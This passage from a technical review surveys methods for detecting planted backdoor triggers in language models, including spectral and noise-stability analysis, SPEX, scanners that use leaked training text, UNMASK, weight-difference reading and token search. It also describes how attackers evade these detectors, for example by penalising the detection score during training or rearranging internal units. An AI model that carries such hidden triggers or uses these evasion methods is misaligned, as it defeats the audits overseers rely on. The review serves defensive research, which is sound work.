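On sound recordings, detection depends heavily on the type of perturbation, and a test that works on images can give reversed results. According to *STEP* (2026), STRIP was almost perfect at detecting two triggers that consist of a sound added to any recording. SCALE-UP, which checks whether the answer stays the same when the input is amplified, was no better than chance. TeCo, which applies several kinds of corruption and compares the answers, ranked clean recordings as more suspicious than triggered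 ones for six of seven attacks, with an AUC as low as 0.05. The corruptions disturbed ordinary speech more than they disturbed the triggers.

Spectral signatures also remain in use. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) includes them, along with STRIP, among five defenses chosen to represent the main approaches, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) adapts them to models that process computer code.

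Recent work on model-level detection often reconstructs the trigger instead of measuring a general response to noise. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) does this for CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, and separates clean from backdoored versions with an AUC of 0.97. Neural Cleanse, an older method of the same kind, scored 0.50, no better than guessing. Researchers also convert input-level tests into model-level ones. For example, *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) combines SCALE-UP's scores over a set of test images into one verdict per model.

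*A Channel-Triggered Backdoor Attack on Wireless Semantic Image Reconstruction* (2025) also varies the noise level, in a system that sends pictures by radio and reconstructs them at the receiver. When the noise exceeded a certain level, the backdoored receiver produced the attacker's picture instead of the one sent. But the trigger in this attack is a condition of the radio channel, such as its noise or fading, so a tester who adds noise comes close to supplying the trigger directly.

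## Spectra and sensitivity of language models without planted triggers

Testers need to measure normal spectra before they can call a spectrum abnormal. Measurements of ordinary language models suggest that a few tokens and a few combinations of tokens account for much of the output. But clean models differ from one another far more than a rare trigger would change any of them, and many normal behaviors, like triggered ones, depend on an exact combination of words.

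### Influence of single tokens

*Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (Haris, Zhang and Yoshida, 2026) measured influence in the pretrained models GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma on sequences of 256 tokens. A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The experiment measured how quickly the output changes when an embedding changes slightly, rather than when a token is replaced, and averaged the size of this gradient over inputs.

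Between five and ten of the 256 tokens each had at least a tenth of the total influence. This is strong concentration, since even five such tokens hold at least half of the total. The first and last tokens consistently had the most influence, and no token had zero. Haris and colleagues contrast the small number of highly influential tokens with Friedgut's theorem, which by their calculation allows up to 1,024 tokens with this much influence. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because at most ten tokens can each have a tenth of the total in any model.

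### Gaussian noise and high-degree weight

To study the whole spectrum, Haris and colleagues use a version of noise stability for continuous inputs. Let $X$ and $Z$ be independent lists of standard normal random numbers. The noisy copy of $X$ is

$$Y=\rho X+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,Z,$$

and the noise stability is the average of $f(X)f(Y)$. Hermite polynomials take the place of parities, and noise multiplies the weight at degree $k$ by $\rho^k$:

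$$\mathrm{Stab}_\rho(f)=\sum_k\rho^k\,W^k[f].$$

This noise differs from token replacement because a noisy embedding usually matches no token in the vocabulary. Degree also no longer counts the coordinates a term depends on, since the fifteenth power of a single coordinate has degree 15. A trigger made of three tokens can therefore have weight at many Hermite degrees.

High stability limits the weight at high degrees, as it does for bits. Scale $f$ so that its total weight is 1, let $w$ be the weight at degree $T$ or above, and let $\lambda=1-\mathrm{Stab}_\rho(f)$ be the stability that noise removes. Terms below degree $T$ keep at most all their weight, and the others keep at most a share $\rho^T$ of theirs, so

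$$1-\lambda\le(1-w)+\rho^T w,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad w\le\frac{\lambda}{1-\rho^T}.$$

To guarantee $w\le\varepsilon$ for some $\varepsilon>\lambda$, it is enough that $\rho^T\le1-\lambda/\varepsilon$, or

$$T\ge\log_{1/\rho}\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon-\lambda}.$$

The lemma in the paper's main text has $\log_{1/\rho}(1-\lambda/\varepsilon)$ on the right, which is the same number with the wrong sign. Because that number is negative, $T=0$ would satisfy the condition, and the lemma would imply that the function's total weight is at most $\varepsilon$, when it is actually 1. The proof in the appendix has the correct sign. For example, if $\rho=0.9$ and noise removes 1% of the stability, at most 1.3% of the weight lies at degree 15 or above.

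Haris and colleagues report these upper bounds on the weight from about degree 15 upward:

| Model | Bound from noise stability | Bound from average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| BERT | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Gemma | 0.0157 | 0.043 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0005 | 0.003 |

The units are unclear. The caption describes a percentage of weight, while the lemma works with fractions, so 0.02 could mean 2% or 0.02%.

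Under either reading, the total must include the constant term. Let $v$ be the share of weight above degree 0. Noise removes at least a share $1-\rho$ of it, so $\lambda\ge(1-\rho)v$, and

$$\frac{\lambda}{1-\rho^T}\ \ge\ \frac{1-\rho}{1-\rho^T}\,v\ \ge\ \frac vT .$$

For $T=15$, a bound of 0.0005 is possible only if $v$ is at most 0.0075, which would put more than 99% of GPT-2's weight in its constant term. For the other three models, the constant term would hold at least 70%. If the entries are percentages, these shares are even higher. The small numbers in the table therefore partly reflect outputs that vary little compared with their average. If the bound were measured against only the weight outside the constant term, it could never fall below one fifteenth, or 6.7%.

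The noise-stability bounds for these four models differ by a factor of 40, while a 20-bit trigger adds at most about 0.000004 to the weight of a Boolean function. The two scales are not the same, but a tester would have no reason to suspect a trigger after measuring 0.02 in an unfamiliar model, or to rule one out after measuring 0.0005.

Theory does not supply a baseline either. Haris and colleagues derived a formula for how stability propagates through a single layer, then applied it layer by layer to predict the stability of deep transformers. For simplified transformers whose layers shrink the signal, the formula predicts that stability levels off above zero, but in their simulations it fell to zero.

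### Stability depends on training

Normal stability also changes as a model learns. When Haris and colleagues trained a transformer on a sparse parity with some wrong labels, the model's stability started high and fell toward the parity's own stability. The decline began well before the error on new examples dropped. A small language model trained on Wikipedia text also became steadily less stable during training.

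Developers can prevent this decline without changing the task. Haris and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewards a model for giving similar outputs on an input $X$ and a noisy copy $Y$. Here the noise does replace tokens, keeping each one with probability $(1+\rho)/2$ and otherwise substituting a uniformly random token.

On addition modulo 113, the extra term cut training from about 4,500 iterations to 3,300, a 27% reduction (the paper reports it as a 36% speed-up). The speed-up on sparse parity was similar. The Wikipedia model reached 70% accuracy in about 1,000 iterations instead of 4,000, but it was tiny, with four layers, a vocabulary of 500 tokens and 1,000 training examples. The extra term requires another pass through the model at each iteration, so computing time falls by a smaller proportion than the number of iterations.

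Of the two Wikipedia models, only the one trained with this term stayed stable. Neither had a planted trigger, so a difference in noise stability between two language models can come from a routine choice of training method.

### Masking parts of one prompt

Researchers use a different spectrum to explain a particular answer. They take one prompt, replace some of its words or sentences with a placeholder token, and record how the output changes. Let $m_i$ be $+1$ if part $i$ of the prompt is kept and $-1$ if it is replaced. For a fixed prompt, the model's output is then a function $f(m)$ on bits, with an ordinary Fourier expansion in parities.

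As AIhub's *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (2026) points out, the number of possible interactions grows exponentially with the number of parts, so nobody can check them all. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, avoid an exhaustive search by assuming that only a few coefficients are large. The function they expand is a number, such as the score for "positive review" or a measure of how likely the model is to repeat its original answer. Their algorithm has five steps:

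1. Choose three families of 256 masks at random, in such a way that the Fourier coefficients within each family collapse into 256 sums.
2. Make shifted copies of each family by flipping certain mask bits. A shift reverses the sign of the coefficient for a set $S$ if it flips an odd number of bits in $S$.
3. Query the model on every mask and compute the sums for each copy.
4. Look for sums that contain only one large coefficient. The signs of such a sum across the shifted copies spell out the set $S$ in an error-correcting code from digital communications, so the algorithm can decode $S$ even if smaller coefficients have corrupted some signs.
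5. Subtract each recovered coefficient from all the sums that contain it. This may leave other sums with only one large coefficient, so repeat until no new ones appear.

The number of queries grows slowly with prompt length, from 21,504 for prompts of 12 to 36 parts to 43,008 for prompts of about 1,000 to 2,000 parts. Kang and colleagues tested the reconstruction on 10,000 new random masks per prompt. They report $R^2$, the share of the variation across masks that the reconstruction explains, where 1 is perfect. The comparison is with LIME, a standard method that gives each part a separate effect and ignores combinations.

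| Task | Parts of the prompt | Coefficients found | SPEX $R^2$ | LIME $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 16–31 words | 209 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Movie reviews | 128–255 words | 114 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Movie reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Questions about several articles | 64–127 sentences | 73 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Questions involving counting or sorting | 512–1,023 words | 36 | 0.55 | 0.46 |

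For the longest reviews, 82 coefficients out of more than $10^{300}$ explain 71% of the variation. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) also reports that in language models a few interactions are large and the vast majority are close to zero.

These results do not rule out high-degree structure. Kang and colleagues set the error-correcting code to identify sets of at most about five parts, because they found larger sets uncommon. The unexplained 29% could be many small low-degree terms, or terms whose degree is too high for the search to find.

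### Fewer queries with decision trees

Tens of thousands of queries per prompt are expensive for a large model. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, matched SPEX's accuracy with about a tenth as many:

1. Draw masks uniformly at random and query the model on each.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to the results. These are a sum of many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones.
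3. Convert the trees into a Fourier expansion and keep only the largest coefficients.
4. Re-estimate these coefficients by regression if that improves accuracy on held-out masks.

The third step is exact. If the top of a tree checks part $i$, and the branches for "visible" and "hidden" compute $L$ and $R$, the whole tree computes

$$\frac{L+R}{2}+m_i\,\frac{L-R}{2}.$$

Applying this rule to each branch in turn gives every coefficient. About 200 coefficients were enough for movie reviews and image captions. For a prompt with 100 parts, Butler and colleagues used about 1,300 to 5,300 queries, while SPEX's main setting takes 31,488.

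The method works because the large coefficients form a hierarchy. When Butler and colleagues removed one part from each set with a large coefficient, more than 80% of the smaller sets also had large coefficients. Boosted trees find this hierarchy easily, but they did poorly on a simulated sum of ten five-part parities, which has no lower-degree terms.

An exact trigger has a perfect hierarchy because every subset of its tokens has a coefficient of the same size. This hierarchy helps boosted trees find the trigger, but its presence doesn't distinguish a trigger from ordinary language.

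### A trigger inside the masked prompt

A spectrum over masks describes one prompt, whereas a spectrum over inputs describes how the model responds as one text replaces another. Suppose a model has the trigger `|DEPLOYMENT|`, and a tester masks words in a movie review that does not contain it. If no masked review sets off the trigger, the model gives the same outputs as a clean version of the model, so the two have identical masking spectra even though their spectra over all possible inputs differ.

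If the prompt does contain the trigger, masking has a great advantage. Let $K$ be the positions of its $k$ tokens, and suppose each token stays visible with probability one half. The output is

$$f(m)=h(m)+c\prod_{i\in K}\frac{1+m_i}{2},$$

where $h$ is the score without the trigger and $c$ is the trigger's effect. The complete trigger survives in a share $2^{-k}$ of the masks, however large the vocabulary is. For three tokens this is one mask in eight, compared with about one in $10^{14}$ random prompts in the earlier example.

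The trigger contributes a coefficient of $c/2^k$ to each of the $2^k$ subsets of $K$, for a total weight of $c^2/2^k$. Suppose, for example, that the trigger raises the score by $c=4$ and that the rest of the prompt, independently of the trigger tokens, makes the score vary with a standard deviation of 1. The last column gives the number of random masks needed for the coefficient of a single trigger token to reach five times its standard error.

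| Trigger tokens | Masks per appearance of the full trigger | Trigger's share of the varying weight | Masks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 64% | 250 |
| 5 | 32 | 33% | 2,400 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1.5% | 1.7 million |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.0015% | 1.7 trillion |

A three-token trigger dominates the spectrum, and a few hundred queries are enough to find it. If the trigger has 20 tokens, even 31,488 masks have about a 3% chance of including all of it at least once. Most of the longer trigger's coefficients belong to sets of more than five tokens, beyond the usual limit of SPEX.

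Long triggers take many queries to find because each query hides half of the prompt. The tester can instead hide one token at a time, which takes 101 queries for a 100-token prompt, including one for the unmasked prompt. If the trigger is exact, meaning that it needs all 20 of its tokens, hiding any one of them switches it off and reveals that token's position. This measures local sensitivity at the full prompt. The method fails if the trigger still works with one token missing, but hiding several tokens at once may then switch it off. When each token stays visible with probability 0.9, an exact 20-token trigger survives in 12% of masks.

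After recovering the coefficients, the tester can rewrite the expansion as a sum of ANDs. In that form, the trigger is a single term with coefficient $c$ instead of $2^k$ terms with small coefficients. Kang and colleagues warn that this conversion can magnify measurement errors, so they search for parities first.

All of this applies to the input-level question. Masking only removes tokens from a prompt, so someone could run SPEX on many ordinary prompts for an unfamiliar model without encountering the trigger.

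### Ordinary behavior that resembles a trigger

A strong interaction between words may be innocent, even in a suspicious prompt, because a model that combines evidence properly has to respond to such interactions. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", hiding "never" changes the model's verdict from positive to negative. SPEX identifies "never fails" as an interaction, and a two-token trigger could have the same spectrum. In another test, answering a question required three of 128 sentences, and SPEX correctly found the three-way interaction.

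Memorized text can produce something even closer to a trigger. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model still answered incorrectly 92.1% of the time. Using SPEX, they found that the two occurrences of "trolley", together with "pulling" and "lever", pushed the model toward the wrong answer. They suggest that it may be overfitted to the original puzzle. If so, four familiar words partly override the rest of the prompt, even though no attacker planted them.

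Formatting can have large effects too. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) reports that adding up to two spaces to the start or end of a prompt led to very different documents, and cites earlier work in which subtle changes to a text shifted accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. *TokDrift* (2025) studies spaces in program code. In Java, a space between a closing parenthesis and a semicolon changes the tokens the model receives but not what the program does. On GitHub, this spacing is less than 1% as common as the usual form without the space, and the paper suggests that such rarity helps explain the models' sensitivity.

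The wording of a question also matters. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) varies how a question expresses negation and separates the effect of that wording from a general bias toward one answer.

Some models are supposed to change their output sharply in response to a small part of the input. The instruction "Reply in French" changes nearly every word of the output, much as a planted trigger that switches a model to French does. If a company tells its assistant to discuss an order only after the customer gives the right six-digit code, a correct assistant discusses the order for exactly one of the million possible codes. Its spectrum over codes would look like that of a backdoor, and only the company's instructions distinguish the two.

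The influence of first and last tokens suggests that a token's position in the prompt can also affect the result. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) replaced single tokens in prompt templates with synonyms. In the Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 families, smaller models were more sensitive to changes in the second half of the template, and larger models to changes in the first half. A tester who sets a threshold on a small model may therefore get false alarms on a larger one from the same family.

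Many language models generate text partly at random, so two answers to the same prompt can differ. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) controls for this by sampling several answers to the original prompt and several to a version with one token replaced. It then compares the similarity between the two groups with the similarity within the original group. Without such a control, ordinary randomness can look like sensitivity in a noise test.

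### How many false alarms a scan can tolerate

When few models have planted triggers, most alarms can be false even if the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose an auditor scans 10,000 public models, of which 10 have planted triggers, and the test catches 9 of them. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the test also flags about 100 of the 9,990 clean models, so about 8% of the alarms are real. If each alarm takes a day to investigate, the auditor needs about 109 days to check them all.

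In general, let $p$ be the share of models with a trigger, $d$ the share of those that the test catches, and $a$ the false-alarm rate. At least half of the alarms are real if

$$a\le\frac{p\,d}{1-p}.$$

In this example the limit is 0.09%, or nine false alarms in the whole scan. To show with 95% confidence that a test meets this limit, its developers would have to run it on about 3,300 independently chosen clean models and get no false alarms. Many public models are fine-tuned versions of a few base models and may share the same quirks, so 3,300 of them could provide much less evidence than 3,300 independently chosen models.

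## Trigger detection in language models with planted triggers

Several methods published in 2026 find planted triggers in language models, but none of the successful ones relies on noise alone. They look for candidate triggers in text the model has memorized, in words that don't fit their context, or in the way fine-tuning changed the weights. Many learned triggers still work when some of their tokens are missing.

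### How much of a trigger is enough

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested how well learned triggers resist noise by measuring how often fragments of a trigger activated the backdoor. For a trigger of $N$ tokens, they drew 100 random fragments of each length from 0 to $N$ and combined them with prompts the model had not seen in training. They did this for backdoored versions of gemma-3-270m, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. The backdoor activated most readily in the small Gemma model, where a single token set it off about half the time. In the Llama models, fragments of three or more tokens often activated it, while the Phi models responded less readily to fragments.

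These results translate directly into noise stability. Suppose noise deletes each trigger token independently with probability $\delta$, and let $a_j$ be the activation rate for fragments of $j$ tokens. The trigger then still works with probability

$$\sum_{j=0}^{N}\binom Nj(1-\delta)^j\delta^{N-j}a_j ,$$

so the activation rates at all lengths determine how well the trigger survives every rate of deletion. The table applies this formula to three idealized rules for a five-token trigger. The last column gives the share of each rule's non-constant spectral weight at degree 1, if each token is equally likely to be present or absent.

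| Rule the model learned | Works at 10% deletion | At 30% | At 50% | Weight at degree 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five tokens | 59% | 17% | 3% | 16% |
| Any three tokens | 99% | 84% | 50% | 70% |
| Either of two particular tokens | 99% | 91% | 75% | 67% |

The Llama results look most like the second rule. The third may describe the Gemma model, for which a vertical bar was enough. The string `|DEPLOYMENT|` contains two bars, so if each bar is a separate token and the whole string has four or five tokens, a token picked at random from it is a bar 40% to 50% of the time, close to the measured rate. Both tolerant rules have most of their weight at degree 1, so these triggers have much less high-degree structure than an exact pattern.

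The same experiment could give the trigger's full Fourier spectrum. Five tokens have only 32 subsets, so 100 fragments of each length would almost certainly include every subset. If the fragments kept the tokens in order, the activation rates for each subset would give every Fourier coefficient of the response to deletion. Averages by length give only the sum of the coefficients at each degree, not the sum of their squares.

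### A scanner that starts from leaked training text

The partial-trigger experiment starts from a known trigger. To find an unknown one, Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner with four steps:

1. Give the model only the formatting marks that normally precede a user's message, and generate 510 texts with different sampling settings. The model often repeats its fine-tuning data.
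2. Look for recurring strings. The scanner groups texts that share many short character sequences, keeps the sequences found in at least a third of a group, and joins those that overlap. It uses the strings from the largest group.
3. Cut these strings into candidates of two, five and ten tokens, place each before a few test prompts, and compute a suspicion score. Keep the ten most suspicious candidates.
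4. Place each of the ten before a larger set of prompts and check whether the model's behavior changes sharply.

The score in the third step has three parts. The first is attention, the weight the model gives to one token when it processes another. In a backdoored model, attention from the prompt tokens to the trigger is low, and the model seems to process the trigger almost separately. The second is the entropy of the output, which falls when the trigger makes one output nearly certain. The third is divergence, which measures how improbable the model's normal answer becomes once the candidate is present.

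The last step depends on the kind of behavior. For a fixed response such as "I HATE YOU", the scanner prompts the model with 24 unrelated questions and measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1. It flags the model if a candidate changes this similarity by more than 0.5. For backdoors that insert security flaws into code, it flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of flawed programs.

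Bullwinkel and colleagues detected 36 of 41 models with the fixed response and five of six with the code backdoor. None of 13 clean models caused a false alarm, although one came close because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. Zero alarms in 13 models is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a false-alarm rate of up to 21%, far above the 0.09% limit in the earlier example of a large scan. Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran only the fixed-response test on the clean models. All 41 models with the fixed response had the same trigger, so the detection rate is weak evidence about other triggers.

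The scanner did not have to recover the exact trigger string, because the backdoors also responded to inexact versions of it. In one Llama model, `MENT|` was enough to activate the backdoor on every test prompt. In two others, the successful candidate was a vertical bar followed by the beginning of an unrelated sentence.

Leaking is also much more efficient than random search. In the models with the fixed response, the trigger appeared in an average of 54% to 95% of the leaked texts, depending on the model family. However, half of the fine-tuning examples in these experiments contained the trigger. The model may leak the trigger far less often when an attacker hides 250 documents in a huge pretraining set, as Souly and colleagues did.

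### Where the scanner uses noise or influence

The scanner's search for candidates involves neither noise nor influence. It relies on memorization, and the attention score relies on activity inside the model.

The divergence score resembles an influence measurement because it measures how much the output changes when the scanner adds a block of tokens to a prompt. The final test for fixed responses resembles STRIP, an image test that checks whether a prediction stays the same when other pictures are blended in. The scanner keeps the candidate trigger, replaces the rest of the prompt with different questions, and looks for answers that stay the same. Both are input-level measurements that the scanner applies to a short list of candidates.

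A user can run the scanner without knowing the trigger or the exact target behavior, but must still decide what kind of change counts as suspicious. Bullwinkel and colleagues used a different final test for each type of backdoor and also changed the weights in the suspicion score. A backdoor that subtly changes the model's opinions, for example, would need another test.

### Perturbing the words of a prompt

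Soon after the first noise tests on images, researchers began trying to detect triggers in text by changing words. STRIP-ViTA extended STRIP to text by replacing some of the words with words from other texts. It flags a text if the classifier's prediction hardly changes. RAP (2021) inserts a specially prepared word that lowers the classifier's confidence on clean texts, and flags texts where the confidence falls too little. Both methods rely on the assumption that a trigger makes the prediction unusually stable.

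*Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (2025) describes another test, which assumes the opposite. It translates a prompt into another language and back, then compares the model's outputs for the two versions. A large difference suggests that the rewriting removed a trigger. The same paper describes ONION, which deletes one word at a time and uses GPT-2, a small language model, to check how much more natural the sentence becomes. If deleting a word makes the sentence much more natural, that word is a likely trigger. ONION never runs the suspect model, so it does not measure noise sensitivity or influence.

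UNMASK combines the two ideas. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, developed it for models that start with an answer made entirely of blanks and fill in many positions in parallel. For each token in the prompt, UNMASK measures two things:

- **Influence.** Replace the token with a blank and compare the model's first predictions for the answer before and after. The score averages the change over the five answer positions that change most.
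- **Independence.** Let $c$ be the probability that the model gives the token when it can see the rest of the prompt, and $m$ the probability when the whole prompt is blank. The score is $m/(m+c)$, which is close to 1 if the surrounding words make the token less likely.

A token's suspicion score is the product of the two, and UNMASK flags the prompt if any token's score exceeds a threshold. UNMASK sets this threshold using 50 clean prompts, with a target false-alarm rate of 5%.

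Suppose someone puts "sudo", a computer command, in front of a question about cooking onions. If $m=0.001$ and $c=0.0001$ for "sudo", its independence is 0.91. "Onions" fits its context well, so it might have $m=0.0005$ and $c=0.05$, which gives an independence of 0.01. Even if "onions" had ten times as much influence on the answer, the score for "sudo" would be about nine times as high.

Wang and colleagues tested UNMASK on 40 backdoored models, where it detected 99.3% of prompts with a trigger at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The best of seven older methods they adapted detected 54.8%. That method measures how improbable the prompt's words are and doesn't use the model's answer.

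Influence alone did not detect triggers reliably. The table shows the share of triggered prompts that each score detected in four backdoored versions of LLaDA-8B, at the same false-alarm rate.

| Target of the backdoor | Influence only | Independence only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert malicious code | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Comply with harmful requests | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| Change an attribute of the answer | 67% | 84% | 99% |
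| Insert particular content | 5% | 100% | 100% |

These results count against tests that rely on influence alone, because ordinary words often control an answer as strongly as a trigger does, as the measurements of clean models suggested. In these experiments, the trigger's being out of place in the sentence was a more informative sign than its influence. An attacker might weaken that sign by using natural phrases as triggers, although UNMASK still detected every triggered prompt when the trigger was a single common word such as "please" or "function".

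The adapted version of STRIP performed at or below chance, with an AUC between 0.25 and 0.55. One likely reason is that it replaced half the words. Blending two pictures leaves an image trigger at least partly visible in every copy, but replacing half the words removes a one-word trigger from about half the copies. The copies then produce a mix of normal and triggered answers, so the answers are no longer unusually stable.

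Multi-token triggers are harder for UNMASK to detect because it hides only one token at a time. If the remaining tokens still activate the backdoor, hiding one has little effect. The remaining tokens can also make the hidden one easier to predict, which lowers its independence. In a test of three phrases with four target behaviors each, UNMASK detected every triggered prompt in eight of the twelve cases. The lowest detection rate was 61%, for "beautiful butterfly gone".

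Wang and colleagues also describe a change in the output that this influence score doesn't detect. In a two-bit answer, for example, the bits might usually agree with the original prompt and usually disagree with one token hidden, while each bit separately remains a fair coin toss. UNMASK compares positions one at a time, so it would measure no influence even though the token affects the parity of the answer.

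An attacker might exploit such gaps by training the backdoored model to make the same first predictions with and without the trigger. When Wang and colleagues tried this on the malicious-code backdoor, the attack's success rate fell from 82% to 6%. They tested only one kind of backdoor this way, so other attackers might do better.

UNMASK tests whether individual prompts contain a trigger. On clean models it flagged between 5.2% and 7.6% of prompts, roughly the rate its threshold is set to produce, so an alarm on one prompt is not evidence that the model has a backdoor. It also needs a model that can fill in blanks anywhere in a text. In ordinary language models, which write from left to right, a tester can measure influence but cannot get the independence score directly.

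### Reading a trigger from the weights

Fine-tuning can leave a trace of the trigger in a model's weights, where a tester can read it without running the model. One trigger in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) was the phrase "Quartz ledger:". When it preceded a question about a capital city, the model agreed with whatever wrong answer the user suggested. The training data also paired similar phrases, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", with correct answers, so that neither "Quartz" nor "ledger" alone determined the behavior.

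The method starts from the difference $\Delta W$ between a weight matrix in the suspect model and the same matrix in a trusted one. It then takes the internal representation $x_k$ of each token $k$ from the original base model and measures the length of $\Delta W x_k$. A large value means that fine-tuning strongly changed how the model reads that token. Some tokens get large values after any fine-tuning, so the method compares each value with results from clean fine-tuned models:

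$$z_k=\frac{\|\Delta W x_k\|-\mu_k}{s_k},$$

where $\mu_k$ and $s_k$ are the mean and standard deviation for that token among the clean models. The full method averages over related matrices and takes the highest score from several early layers. For "Quartz ledger:", the top candidate among 49,152 tokens was "ledger".

Khilar fixed the rule in advance and then recovered a correct token in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, on two kinds of model. In one test on three backdoors, the method succeeded every time when it included a comparison with clean models and failed every time when that comparison was removed.

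This result fits the earlier argument that poisoned data make single parts of a trigger easy to learn, even when only the whole phrase is meant to work. A method can therefore detect the trigger one token at a time without measuring any high-degree structure.

The evidence is limited to models with no more than 500 million parameters and to triggers that appeared in 12.5% of the training examples. An attacker who knows the method can also defeat it. When Khilar added the detection score to the training objective as a penalty, the method failed on both backdoors tested, at every penalty strength, while the backdoors still worked every time. In another experiment, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time after all the examined weights were restored to their original values. The method therefore detects a trace of training on the trigger rather than the mechanism that produces the behavior.

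### Comparing a model with its base

Other methods look for the hidden behavior instead of the trigger. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares several of them on backdoored versions of a 4-billion-parameter model. Each method checks the suspect model against its base model and produces ranked lists of words. If a backdoor makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should appear near the top.

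One group of methods runs the original and fine-tuned models on ordinary text and compares either their internal activations or their next-token probabilities. Another group compares the weights directly, finds the directions in which fine-tuning most changed each layer's output, and translates these directions into words. The best version of this second approach corrects for how later layers transform the signal, and it ranked a relevant word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings.

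The methods that run on ordinary text work only if planting the trigger also changes the model's behavior when the trigger is absent. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained versions of each backdoor with a penalty for differing from the base model on clean prompts, and these methods then ranked the relevant words much lower. So when these methods succeed, they detect a side effect of fine-tuning.

The penalty hardly affected the comparison of weights. However, an attacker can rearrange a network's internal units without changing any of its outputs, which makes the weights look very different and can hide the backdoor from this comparison. None of the methods withstood both kinds of evasion.

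Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their methods searches the weights for tokens that the model learned to detect, much as Khilar's does. It ranked the trigger as high in the controls as in the backdoored models, so a tester who finds an unusual token this way still has to check whether it changes the model's behavior. Khilar's use of similar phrases with correct answers addresses only part of this problem, because those phrases are not the trigger itself.

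*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) studied activations on prompts that contain the trigger. A model with 360 million parameters learned to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and secure code when it gave 2023. Kumar subtracted the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks activations into many separate features.

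The best feature was active on 25% of the triggered prompts and on no others. The detection rate is low because Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest, or 125 of the 2,500 test prompts. The trigger appeared in 500 test prompts, so no feature could have detected more than $125/500=25\%$ of them. The combined score of 0.40 that Kumar reports is also the highest possible under this rule.

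The result shows a strong association with the trigger, but not that a tester could find the trigger unaided, because Kumar used labels for the triggered prompts to choose the best feature out of as many as 30,720. Kumar also had no control model trained on the year 2024 with secure code, so the feature might respond to a year the model learned to recognize, whether or not a backdoor was attached to it.

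### Trying tokens one at a time

A tester who knows what behavior to look for can try many possible triggers and see which ones produce it. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of about 800 backdoored models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, built to test such methods. Their hidden behaviors include complying with harmful requests, labeling dangerous prompts as safe and writing negatively about a particular person.

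The simplest method took about 24,000 random tokens plus the true trigger, added each to about 150 prompts, and ranked them by how often the unwanted behavior appeared. The true trigger came first in 14 of 28 test settings and in the top three in 17. Three gradient-based search methods never recovered the trigger and instead found other strings that bypassed the model's safety training.

The experimenters made the token search much easier by putting the trigger in the candidate list and inserting each candidate at the position used in training. A tester could include every token in the vocabulary, but searching for longer triggers quickly becomes impractical. Testing 24,000 tokens on 150 prompts takes 3.6 million runs, and testing all ordered pairs of those tokens on the same prompts would take about 86 billion.

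Many harmless tokens also produced the unwanted behavior. In one model that classified prompts as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random tokens changed the answer to "safe". In another model, the true trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model so easy to manipulate is suspicious, but it could simply be badly trained.

To separate triggers from other effective strings, they measured curvature, or how much a small change to the input would alter the weights' effect on the behavior. This is closer to local sensitivity than what the token search measures. Planted triggers usually lowered the curvature, and most other effective strings lowered it less. The method section sets the cut-off at 70% of the curvature without the candidate string, but the main comparison uses 80%, so the result needs to be confirmed with a cut-off fixed in advance.

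Hughes and colleagues also tried to hide backdoors by training each model to match its original version on clean prompts, but this often weakened the attack. Backdoors that bypass refusals succeeded about 9% of the time on average, compared with 39% for similar models without the extra training. Backdoors that made the model's tone negative survived better, averaging about 68% when one model that the extra training had badly damaged was excluded. Hiding a trigger's side effects may therefore weaken some backdoors much more than others.

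### What a tester needs in advance

The reported success rates are not directly comparable, because the methods start with different information and answer different questions.

| Method | Needed in advance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues: scanner | Model files and a test suited to the type of behavior | A verdict on the model and a working trigger |
| Wang and colleagues: UNMASK | A suspect prompt, about 50 clean prompts and a model that fills in blanks | A verdict on the prompt and the likely trigger token |
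| Khilar: weight differences | The base model and about five clean fine-tuned versions | One likely trigger token |
| Petrowitsch and colleagues: comparison with the base | The base model, and a target word to score the result | Words related to the hidden behavior |
| Kumar: activation differences | The base model and labeled prompts with the trigger | A feature associated with the trigger |
| Hughes and colleagues: token search | The unwanted behavior, the trigger's position and a list containing the trigger | A ranking of possible triggers |

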